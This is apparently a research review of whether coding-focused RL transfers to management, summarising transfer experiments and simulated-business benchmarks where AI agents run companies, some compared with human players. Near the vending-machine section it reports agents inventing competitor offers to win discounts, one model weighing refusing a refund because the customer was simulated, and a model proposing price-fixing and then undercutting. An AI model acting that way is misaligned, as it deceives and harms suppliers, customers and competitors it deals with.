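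The experiment is still decent evidence that working habits can carry over to a different subject. But both the office tasks and the software tasks had fixed goals and automatic checks, so it is not evidence about open-ended work. It also tested whether office training improves programming, whereas the question here is whether software training improves management. A model that has already had a lot of software training may gain little from more of it, even if office training helps it to program.

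### Training on coding, testing on coding

In October 2026, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, reported on a second experiment at Surge AI. The model was Kimi K2.7 Code, which is much stronger at programming than Qwen was. It practised on 1,000 requests to change existing programs and 700 command-line tasks, with reinforcement learning only and no warm-up. For changes to existing programs, the reward was

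reward = share of requested checks passed × (1 if all existing tests still pass, otherwise 0)

A model that meets three of 12 new requirements without breaking any existing feature gets a reward of 0.25, but a model that breaks an existing feature gets zero even if it meets all 12. The command-line tasks had no existing tests, so their reward was the share of checks passed.

Partial credit matters because the algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. If the only possible scores are pass and fail, it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same result. With eight attempts and a success rate q on each, the chance of this is

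q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

which comes to 43% if q is 10%, and 66% if q is 5%. Harder tasks thus teach less, unless somebody can divide them into parts to check. A compiler divides up naturally, because it has to handle many separate features of a language. It is much less obvious which parts of a decision to open a second shop deserve credit before the result is known.

The trained model improved on all six tests. Scores are again percentages of tasks solved. They come from single runs, except for two of the baselines, which were taken from public leaderboards.

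| Test | Main difference from the training tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same type of task | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Unfamiliar harness | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, with internet access | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting many hours, unfamiliar harness | 5.0 | 25.0 |

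Some of the larger gains are on tests with few tasks. On SWE-Marathon, for example, the model went from solving one of 20 projects to solving five. Taken together, though, the gains are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of tasks, and they remain statistically significant on the tests released after the researchers had collected their training data. The model also needed fewer steps, with the median on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98.

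SWE-Marathon's projects include reproducing whole software libraries. Experts estimated that some projects would take a person up to 400 hours, and training had included nothing on that scale. The result suggests that practice on shorter software tasks can help with longer ones, at least when someone has specified the finished product.

Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. In one task with 20 numbered requirements, the model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put them where the specification required and passed all 137. Training seems to have helped mainly with finishing a job, since the original model could already do most of the programming required.

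Another example counts against a simple version of the pessimistic hypothesis. One SWE-Marathon task was to write a program that unpacks compressed files, in an environment with no existing tool for that format. The trained model first wrote a program that compresses files, to check whether its unpacker recovered the originals. The checks that determined the reward during training were hidden, so the model could not wait for a test to fail and may have learned to create its own feedback.

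It could do so here because the task defined success exactly: unpacking must return the original file. A manager can also create feedback, for example by trying a new price in one shop before changing it everywhere. But customers may take weeks to react, and the trial doesn't settle whether a higher profit this year is worth a worse reputation later. Every test in the coding study supplied a precise goal, even where the subject was science or media production, so the study doesn't show how the model would choose its own goals.

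### How easily transfer fails

Training on one kind of software task doesn't always help with another. *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of training data on two older Qwen models, which learned by imitating stronger models' successful attempts. Training on SWE-Gym, a set of reported faults to fix, raised the larger model's success at fixing faults from 7.0% to 20.6% but lowered its success at writing tests that reproduce faults from 9.0% to 2.8%. Another set of faults, R2E-Gym, had a similar effect, though a third, SWE-smith, improved both skills.

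Xie and colleagues then built Hybrid-Gym, a set of simpler exercises such as finding a function from its description or listing the other functions it uses. The exercises were meant to train skills that many software tasks share, especially searching through a large project. Training on them raised the model's scores to 32.4% on fixing faults and 16.9% on writing tests, though it had practised neither task. Its score on building software libraries also rose, from 8.3% to 13.5%.

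This is strong support for the idea of shared skills within software, but further trials showed how much depends on details:

- In the function-finding exercise, the model normally wrote its plan into the program as a comment. When the researchers had it put the plan in a message instead, most of the benefit for fixing faults disappeared. The model apparently needed practice at editing files as well as at finding the right place.
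- Programming puzzles confined to a single file helped little with work on whole projects, even in the same harness.
- Successful attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini made the student model worse, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its actions in separate turns. The student learned to think without acting. Once the researchers joined the turns together, the same attempts became useful.

*Terminal-Universe* (2026) also describes transfer between similar software tasks. A newer Qwen model improved from 47.0% to 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training on about 10,300 attempts at tasks based on software projects.

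If a change as small as where the model writes its plan can prevent transfer between software tasks, we can't assume that software skill will transfer to management. The larger models in the Surge AI experiments may be less sensitive to such changes, but nobody has repeated these trials on them.

### Training that lowers scores elsewhere

Training can also damage skills that the model doesn't practise. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in others. The environments included WebShop, an online shop where the agent looks for a product that fits a description; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck; ALFWorld, a set of household chores; and SciWorld, a set of laboratory experiments. All four have fixed goals, and none involves software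 development.

The table shows success rates in percent for models first given a short warm-up on three of the environments. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Further training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
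| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

In the trials with a warm-up, every model improved greatly at what it practised and got worse at everything else. Liu and colleagues also ran trials without the warm-up. Across both sets, training lowered 16 of the 18 scores in other environments. Training in SciWorld did the least harm to these scores, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld.

Liu and colleagues looked for features that might explain this order. They measured how much the agent had to read at each step, in characters, and how difficult the planning was, using the average number of steps in an attempt and counting failed attempts as the maximum of 50. SciWorld and Sokoban scored fairly high on both. WebShop had plenty to read, but its attempts were shorter, at 34 steps. ALFWorld, the household simulation, needed about 42 steps, nearly as many as SciWorld, but gave the agent only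 about half as much to read. Realism did not seem to matter, since training on the Sokoban puzzle did less damage than training on ALFWorld.

Four environments are far too few to establish such a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. They tested the role of information directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in about half of its practice attempts. After WebShop training, this raised average success in the other three environments from 13.3% to 17.7%. Still, 14 of the 15 scores in unpractised environments stayed below their starting level. They didn't vary planning difficulty in the same way, so the correlation is the only evidence for its role.

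The warm-up helped models keep their skills in the environments it covered, but it also made them more likely to lose skill at Sokoban, which it omitted. After training on WebShop, the model without a warm-up did slightly better at Sokoban than before, while the success rate of the model with a warm-up fell by more than a third.

It isn't clear why this model got worse at tasks outside its training while the Surge AI models improved. The Surge AI models were much larger and practised a wider range of tasks, and LoRA tends to preserve existing skills better than changing the whole model does. But one of them, Qwen, also declined when Mehta and colleagues trained it on the same office tasks a second and third time. Variety may matter more than repetition, which would be a problem for developers who want to improve management skill with software tasks alone.

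### From software to other kinds of work

A training run at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, comes closer to testing whether software skill transfers to management. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for coding agents in about 120,000 practice environments and reports gains in other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi concludes that such training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities". This is evidence that software practice can help with other subjects, although it comes from the model's developer and not from an independent test.

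Xiaomi's method also suggests that this transfer has limits, because the company trained separate specialists for coding, web search, use of other tools, mathematics and general reasoning instead of relying on coding practice to improve the other skills. It then taught a single model from all of them, partly because improving one skill can weaken another. The combined model scored 73.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, close to its coding teacher's 74.2%. On a test of difficult web searches it scored 45.4%, well below the best teacher's 51.7%, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

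*Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) compared small models trained on finished code with small models trained on reconstructions of how someone might have planned, written and revised it. On open-ended research tasks, two versions of the reconstructions raised the quality score from 22.0 to 24.7 and 26.2. They lowered the planning score from 16.1 to 13.4 and 10.4, though a separate planning score rose slightly. Training on material that contains plans therefore doesn't necessarily make a model better at open-ended planning. The comparison can't show what software training itself contributed, because all the models had learned from software.

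Another approach is to test an existing coding agent on business tasks without further training. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) reports a case study of this kind, using software that companies use to manage orders, stock and accounts. The agent was reliable on simple tasks but failed in characteristic ways on complex ones. A central difficulty was connecting the rules of the business with the code that carries them out. Practice at programming may not teach an agent those rules.

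None of these studies trains a model on software and then tests it on management, which is the direction of transfer that matters most here. No other published experiment appears to have done so either, though developers may have unpublished results.

The limited evidence favors the optimistic hypothesis, since working habits do sometimes carry over to new subjects and longer projects. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that training may have helped Qwen apply knowledge it already had. If that is right, a model with good working habits could manage well where its training data covered enough about business. It would still lack local knowledge, and practice on code gives it no experience of choosing between goals when nobody has said which matters more.

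A useful and fairly cheap first test would be to run two versions of Kimi K2.7 Code through CEO-Bench, the simulated software company. Surge AI already has both versions, which differ only in the additional coding practice. Better programming alone could raise profits in the simulation, so the comparison should consider the agents' logged decisions as well as the final cash balance.

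## Simulated companies run by AI agents

In a simulated company, an agent receives some money and a long period to run the business, and has to work out for itself which decisions matter. Researchers can rerun the same simulated year with a different agent. They also write the rules that determine whether the company succeeds, so the results depend partly on how well an agent's usual behavior suits those rules. Agents are usually scored on the cash left at the end, so these tests cover priorities and strategy but not the choice of what the company is for. All the results in this section are for models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they are a better guide to how agents fail than to how well the newest ones would do.

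### A software company for 500 days

CEO-Bench, the simulation of a subscription-software company, models its market in unusual detail. Every customer has a minimum quality that they will accept at a given price. Customers subscribe if the product seems good enough, switch plans if another offers better value, and cancel on a monthly billing day if no plan is acceptable. Chen and colleagues calculate the expected number of new prospects each day as

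reputation × room left in the market × demand conditions × (leads from advertising + referrals)

Demand conditions include the season, the economy and the public's reaction to the company's social media posts. The simulation multiplies the terms together, so a company whose reputation has halved gets half as many prospects from the same advertising.

A decision can look good for weeks before it does harm. If the agent cuts spending on customer support, the saving shows up in the next day's cash. Complaints then stay open longer, the product seems worse to the customers who made them, and their satisfaction sinks slowly because the simulator averages it over time. Some cancel at their next billing date. The cancellations damage the company's reputation, which spreads between related groups of customers, and by then the agent may have changed several other things. Investment has the opposite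 pattern. The agent pays for a research project early, but the improvement arrives after a random delay and may be small. Competitors also catch up with improvements, and they catch up faster with general ones than with those made for a particular group of customers.

The agent has to work this out mainly from 19 tables of records such as orders, subscriptions and support tickets. At the start of each simulated week, the harness deletes the agent's history except for its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit.

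Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. For eight of these models, the table shows the final cash from each one's best run, alongside the rule-based baseline.

| Model | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.8M | One run, no bankruptcy |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6M | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3M | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4M | 1 of 3 |
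| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

Only three of the 16 models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and four models went bankrupt every time. The three models that never went bankrupt still lost most of their money.

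Reporting each model's best run overstates how well models with erratic results usually perform. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so its average was about $3.8 million if bankruptcy counts as zero. All the runs used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events, so they show how much an agent's choices vary but not how it would perform in a different market. Cost may explain why there were so few runs, since Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees and Opus 4.8's cost $348.

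The score also doesn't measure the condition the company is left in. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 had lost all of its customers well before the end. Running a business down is a reasonable way to maximise cash on a known final day, but most owners would want the company to survive past that day.

### The rule-based baseline

The baseline, a fixed program without a language model, earned more than any agent. It sets its prices once, sells to a single customer group, and spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising. It does no market research, never negotiates with large customers, and ignores social media.

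The comparison favours the program in two ways. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it over the full 500 days, on the same seed they used to test the agents, and kept the best. Each agent had three attempts and remembered nothing between them. The program also advertised in the most effective channel for its chosen group, according to a table inside the simulator that agents can't see. Agents had to work out the best channel from sales records, and a guess would have been right only a fifth of the time.

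The result counts against one claim made for CEO-Bench, that success requires continual changes of strategy. On this seed, a program that never changed its strategy did better than agents that revised theirs for 500 days. But the result doesn't mean that a simple program would beat agents in an unfamiliar market. Testing that would require tuning the program on some seeds, without the hidden table, and running it on others.

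Successful agents spent similarly to the program, which puts about 97% of its development money into one customer group. Fable 5 put 88% into improvements for particular groups, Opus 4.8 put 51%, and Grok 4.20, which always went bankrupt, put 11%. CEO-Bench may partly measure whether an agent discovers that targeted spending pays well under these rules. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also chose better advertising channels and forecast their cash more accurately than three models that always went bankrupt. Chen and colleagues compared only five models here, from the top and bottom of the ranking, so they can't tell which of these skills mattered most.

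Chen and colleagues also estimate that the best possible play would earn about $2.2 billion, but this is a much less useful comparison. The calculation includes $424 million of targeted development, or roughly $850,000 a day, for a company that starts with $1 million. They halved their first total to allow for delays and lost customers, but they don't claim that anyone could carry out the plan.

### Shorter runs, weaker competitors and coding harnesses

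Chen and colleagues reran the simulation with changes to see what makes it hard. When they cut it to 50 days and told the agents so, every model they tested still finished with less money than it started with. They conclude that models are weak even at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. This may be too harsh, because 50 days may be too short for any strategy to win customers and earn back the cost. In Fable 5's best 500-day run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and recovered only later.

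The task was generally easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model in this trial, when competitors were weaker, and much easier when there were none. Human managers would presumably also find it easier without competitors, and without human results it is unclear whether competition hurts agents more than it hurts people.

The harness made a large difference. Chen and colleagues ran most tests in a minimal harness with a terminal and tools for reading and editing files. They then tried Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and ended up with less money than in the minimal harness. Chen and colleagues couldn't fully inspect Claude Code or Codex, but they suspect that their instructions, written for software engineering, are responsible. Such instructions might encourage an agent to complete a request and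 stop, while running a company requires continually looking for problems. Memory is another possible cause, because two other coding harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, had failed to manage the agent's history reliably in early runs.

Whichever explanation is right, a firm that uses its existing coding agent for management work may get worse results than it could get from the same model in a simpler harness.

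### Keeping notes on dishonest clients

Unlike CEO-Bench, *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent staff to direct. Each of 12 models runs a simulated start-up with eight employees for a year. The agent starts with $200,000, chooses contracts from a marketplace and decides who works on them. Finishing a contract on time earns the fee, raises the pay of everyone who worked on it and increases the client's trust, which can halve the work that later contracts from that client require. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the fee.

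About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The simulator never identifies these clients, although the instructions warn that some are unreliable and suggest checking their records. The agent sees only its 20 most recent turns, so it will forget which clients cheated it unless it records them in a notes file that it sees every turn.

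Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million over three runs, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Two other models made smaller profits, seven lost money, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. He et al. attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to agents failing to recognise dishonest clients. The three best models accepted these clients' contracts at about a quarter of the next best model's rate. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and had usually listed the clients to avoid by turn 25. In two-thirds of all runs, the notes contained no such list.

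He and colleagues call note-taking the strongest predictor of success, but it is only a correlation across 12 models, and there are exceptions in both directions. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 did and went bankrupt in two of three runs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote almost no notes, accepted 12 contracts from dishonest clients and failed all of them. It still nearly doubled its money, because it completed enough work for honest clients to cover the losses.

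Giving the models a longer conversation history was not a substitute for good notes. In a further trial of four models, three did best with 30 turns of history and GPT-5.4 did best with 20. All four performed worse with more than their best amount, mainly because they did less in each turn.

Some contracts failed even though the agent had the information it needed. The agent can see a contract's advertised workload and how fast each employee works, so if the client is honest, it can calculate whether a team will finish in time. Any of these models could write a program to do that calculation, yet most of them had a substantial share of their failures because they assigned the wrong people or spread them over too many jobs.

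### Raising money before a downturn

A year is a short time in which to test planning for bad conditions. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, built EnterpriseArena, in which an agent manages the finances of a consumer lender for 132 simulated months. The company starts with $15 million and fails if its cash falls below zero. Each month the agent can make up to 20 enquiries but take only one action:

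- Close the books, which produces accurate accounts.
- Ask for money. Lenders agree more readily than shareholders, but loans add interest and repayments. If a request succeeds, between 70% and 100% of the amount arrives one to six months later.
- Do nothing.

The economy starts well and turns bad around months 40 to 60, when most failures occur. An agent therefore has to build a reserve while money is still easy to raise, before the need is obvious.

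Han and colleagues report that 16% of runs survived all 132 months, but the survival rates they list for the 11 models average 19%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Five models never survived. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, survived four of its five runs, while Qwen3.5-397B, which is more than 40 times larger, survived only one of five. Han and colleagues conclude that size doesn't predict success here. Their evidence is thin, because two equally good models with five survivals between them in ten runs would differ by at least this much about one time in five.

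If the small model has an advantage, it may be persistence. It asked for money in 13.5% of months, against 5.2% for its larger relative, and only 24% of its requests succeeded, the lowest rate of any model that made requests. Asking repeatedly is a good strategy in a simulator where a failed request uses up only that month's action. Real investors would probably become less willing to listen to a finance director who kept asking after being refused.

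Two finance professionals, one with over eight years' experience and one with over 14, played the same simulation. Both survived, and their average score of $152 million was almost twice Qwen3.5-9B's. They closed the books in 94% of months and built up a large reserve in the first 20 months. They made few requests for money, but 75% succeeded. Two experts with the same lengths of experience had checked that the simulator's accounts were realistic. If they were the same people, familiarity with the simulator may explain part of the professionals' lead.

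### Bargaining with suppliers

In Vending-Bench 2, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It has to bargain for stock with suppliers who want a higher price. According to Epoch AI, the second version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and the score is the average final balance over five runs. Fable 5 finished with about $5,700, according to Chen and colleagues.

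Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly 11 times as much. It calculated a profit of $206 a day and multiplied it by 302 days, which leaves about two months of the year for setup. Because the estimate doesn't come from people playing, it shows that there is plenty of room for improvement but not how much of it a skilled person would achieve.

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) ranks Claude Opus 4.7 first, GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third, with the newer Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both below Opus 4.7. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, at first suspected a fault in the test. He now attributes Opus 4.8's drop to the removal of a part of post-training meant to teach business skills, a change he says Anthropic described when it released the model. If he is right, Opus 4.8's other improvements did not make up for the lost business training. But Opus 4.8 earned far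 more than Opus 4.7 in the best runs of CEO-Bench, so that training may have taught skills that matter mainly for running vending machines.

One such skill could be persuading suppliers. In Vending-Bench 2, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues object that it can reward promises no real supplier would believe. Petersson describes agents that invented lower offers from competitors to get a discount. Fable 5 also considered refusing a refund for a faulty item because the customer was only simulated. A high balance may therefore come partly from conduct that would be dishonest in a real business, and the balance alone doesn't show whether it did.

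A version with several competing vending machines shows the same problem. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but this isn't comparable with scores from the single-machine version.

To avoid gullible suppliers, *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to decide what price a supplier will accept, and a language model only to put the decision into words. The agent has ¥100,000 and a year to run up to four online shops, with 6,886 products and 576 suppliers based on data from Alibaba's shopping sites. The 152 fraudulent suppliers charge inflated prices, deliver too little or send defective goods.

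The table shows six of the 18 models, averaged over five runs each.

| Model | Final assets | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 5.4% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 6.1% | 0 of 5 |
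| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money by 14 but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Opus 4.7 ranked first at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but only eighth in assets. Fraud has little effect on the final score because even dishonest suppliers deliver goods that the agent can sell, usually at a price within the honest range. But in YC-Bench, a contract with a dishonest client almost always fails. Designers therefore choose how much an agent's carelessness lowers its score, and an agent can score well despite a weakness that would be serious elsewhere.

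More reasoning didn't always help either. GLM-5.2 ended with ¥301,000 on its high reasoning setting and only ¥115,000 on its maximum one.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from experience. An agent that buys the same lamp from the same honest supplier six times could remember the lowest price so far and hold out for something close to it next time. For each agent, they measured how far the prices of repeat orders were above the lowest earlier price, then divided this by the result when the agent's prices were shuffled into a random order. A ratio of 1 would mean that the agent had learned nothing. The median was 1.37, and 16 of the 18 models scored above 1, so most tended to pay more as the year went on. The measure is noisy because opening prices vary between negotiations, but 15 of the models were too far above 1 for chance to be a likely explanation.

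The exceptions were Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. The Qwen model had the best ratio and also earned the most among models with downloadable weights. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen and could have trained it on tasks like those in the test. The code is public, so an independent group could check this. The conflict of interest casts less doubt on the overall ranking, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models take the first four places.

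### Recurring failures

Agents often work out what to do and then don't do it. In YC-Bench, Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one contract at a time, then accepted four on the next turn and went on to average seven at once. The instructions may partly explain this, since they tell the agent to run several contracts together when possible. In a clearer case, Grok 4.20 correctly noted that its money was about to run out, then accepted work from a client whose contracts it had never completed successfully. In EnterpriseArena, Qwen3.5-397B kept requesting forecasts but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until its cash was nearly gone.

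Other agents become passive. In EnterpriseArena, GPT-5.4 examined the lending company in the first month and then did nothing in 99% of the months until the company ran out of money. Opus 4.7 settled early in CEO-Bench on spending less and waiting. An outdated price produces no error message, and in E-Commerce Bench half the models changed their prices fewer than three times a year on average, while seasons and promotions shifted demand.

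Poor timing of cash is a third recurring failure. In E-Commerce Bench, customers' payments reach an online wallet nine days after shipping, and the agent must then move them to its bank account. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, two of them on day 17, before any money from sales had arrived. Agents began 177 days with an overdrawn account, and on 66 of those days the wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall.

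Some weaknesses appear in only one simulator. An agent can spread staff too thinly only if the simulator includes staff, and price-fixing requires competitors who can talk to each other. Even a general weakness such as passivity may depend on the set-up. GPT-5.4 did very badly in EnterpriseArena but came third in YC-Bench, where the instructions give the agent a routine to repeat every turn. Results from one simulator are therefore not enough to show whether a model is a good manager.

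Few of these failures come from a lack of programming skill. YC-Bench and EnterpriseArena require no programming, and agents that can build a cash forecast still run out of cash. Software training might help an agent follow a rule it has written down, since Qwen became better at sticking to requirements after practising on office work. Software training seems less likely to teach an agent to reconsider its prices when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

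## People and AI agents managing the same simulated business

An agent may do badly in a simulated company because it manages poorly or because the simulation is very hard. Giving people the same task helps to distinguish between these explanations. Two studies from the summer of 2026 did this and got opposite results. In one, three people running a simulated online shop earned several times as much as any agent. In the other, 12 of 15 models managing a simulated football club outscored the best of six people.

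### An online shop for a year

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*, put agents and people in charge of a small online shop for 365 simulated days. The shop starts with ¥2,000 in cash and a ¥1,000 deposit, and it holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop automatically buys it from a supplier, who ships it. The manager chooses up to 50 products at a time from 98,843 real ones on Alibaba's wholesale site, sets their prices and can act every 12 simulated hours. The expected number of orders for a product in any hour is

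real demand that day × share of orders at that hour × effect of the shop's rating × exposure × (price / reference price)^(−elasticity)

where elasticity measures how strongly customers react to the price. A new product starts with a fifth of full exposure, reaches full exposure after 14 days, and is down to about half by day 100. A manager who leaves the shelf alone therefore loses customers gradually. The agents' instructions explain the rise in exposure but not the decline.

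Sales appear at once, but the money arrives up to a week after delivery, and returns and bad reviews also take time to appear. Bad reviews lower the shop's rating, which reduces demand for everything it sells. The score is the shop's net assets at the end of the simulation, including money still tied up in orders.

Eight models ran the shop three times in each of two harnesses, 48 runs in all. The simple harness, ReAct, offers only the 26 tools for running the shop. Hermes adds tools for running code, storing memories, writing reusable procedures and delegating to subagents. The three people, who had never run an online shop, each played once, using a dashboard, over five calendar days. Shi and colleagues don't report the players' pay, practice or hours worked.

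The table shows averages over three runs, or over the three people.

| Manager | Final assets | Orders | Profit margin | Actions and look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | ¥217,600 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | ¥59,500 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | ¥52,900 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | ¥40,900 | 996 | 51.3% | 7,257 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | ¥35,600 | 1,808 | 39.9% | 1,138 |
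| Rule-based baseline | ¥24,500 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 3,236 |

The best agent finished with 27.3% of the human average. People made less on each sale than it did but sold nearly five times as much. They were no better than the best agents at avoiding problems, with 12.5% of their orders going wrong in some way, compared with 9.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes. Their main advantage was finding products that many customers wanted. The typical product they stocked had more demand than 56% of the catalogue in June, and more than 80% in December and January. They also tried more expensive goods as their cash grew, then went back to cheap, fast-selling ones if the results were disappointing. When a popular product caused too many problems, they removed it and looked for a similar one for the same customers.

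People also checked or changed something in all 730 decision windows, while Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes used only 22% of the windows in its least active 30 days. But activity can't fully explain why people earned more. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was almost as active as the people and earned less than a fifth as much, and the rule-based baseline, which never missed a check, beat only six of the 16 combinations of model and harness.

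Some agents lost money by acting on false, untested beliefs. In one run, Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones, and it cut its shelf from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. This only lost sales, because each product in the simulation has its own demand. On day 282 of another run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered that the year would end on day 285 and stopped filling empty places on the shelf. Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop was beyond saving and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows.

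Programming made little difference to final assets. They were 53% higher on average with Hermes, which includes code tools, than with ReAct, but three of the eight models never used those tools. Qwen3.7-Max, which gained the most from Hermes, used them only twice across three runs.

### A football club for 20 years

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives each manager a fictional football club to run for 20 seasons. Each of the league's 16 clubs first chooses 25 players from the same pool on the same budget. The game then pauses about 19 times a season so that the manager can trade players, negotiate contracts, invest in facilities and young players, or change the team.

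Nobody can see a player's true ability. Scouts give estimates, and each scout has a permanent bias. The price a seller will accept is also hidden, and it rises when the seller rejects a bid. The board judges results and finances together and can dismiss the manager, who may restart up to three times at the cost of a lower score. For a club that has gained value by the end, the score is

18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

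Here H counts honours (100 for a league title, 20 for a top-four finish), V is the club's gain in net worth after inflation, and M is the value of its players, both in millions and averaged over the last three seasons. The logarithms make each repeated success add less, so a first title adds 17.7 points and a second 8.7. Cash beyond three years' wages counts at 30% of its value. A manager dismissed for good halfway through keeps at most 28% of a positive score.

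Each of the 15 models managed a club in three worlds against scripted rivals. Claude Fable 5 came first among the models with an average of 90.9, while a program that could read the hidden information scored 95.5. A rule-based baseline without that access averaged 17.1, whereas the fixed program in CEO-Bench beat every agent.

The six participants had never played FM-Bench. They all managed the club in the same world, through a web page whose buttons matched the agents' tools. Wang and colleagues don't say what the participants earned for taking part. The last column shows each person's playing time divided by the number of pauses.

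| Player | Score | Outcome | Playing time | Time per pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6 | Completed 20 years | 10 hours | 91 seconds |
| 2 | 60.0 | Completed 20 years | 4 hours | 36 seconds |
| 3 | 5.4 | Dismissed in year 11 | 4 hours | 71 seconds |
| 4 | 2.5 | Dismissed in year 11 | 5 hours | 91 seconds |
| 5 | 0.4 | Dismissed in year 8 | 1.5 hours | 33 seconds |
| 6 | −3.8 | Dismissed in year 13 | 2 hours | 30 seconds |

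Some players may have been dismissed because they rushed, but player 4 spent as long on each decision as the winner did. The lower scores also understate how well those players managed the business, because early dismissal carries a penalty. Player 3 scored 5.4 with the penalty and would have scored at least 17 without it.

An agent could read every contract and fitness rating at each pause without getting tired, while people had to keep track of these by eye. But people remembered earlier seasons, whereas each agent began every pause with only a summary from the game, searchable records and a notebook it had written itself. People could also use outside software, and one used a language model to build a tool that displayed information the web page did not state directly.

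### Possible reasons for the reversal

Six models appear in both studies, so comparing their results can show whether the reversal comes from the choice of models. For the shop, the table gives each model's result with its better harness.

| Model | Football score (best person: 74.6) | Shop assets, share of human average |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.2 | 19% |
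| Qwen3.7-Max | 80.7 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0 | 16% |

All six models did better than the best person at football, though Opus 4.8 only narrowly, and all six did far worse than people in the shop. The choice of models therefore does not explain the difference between the two results.

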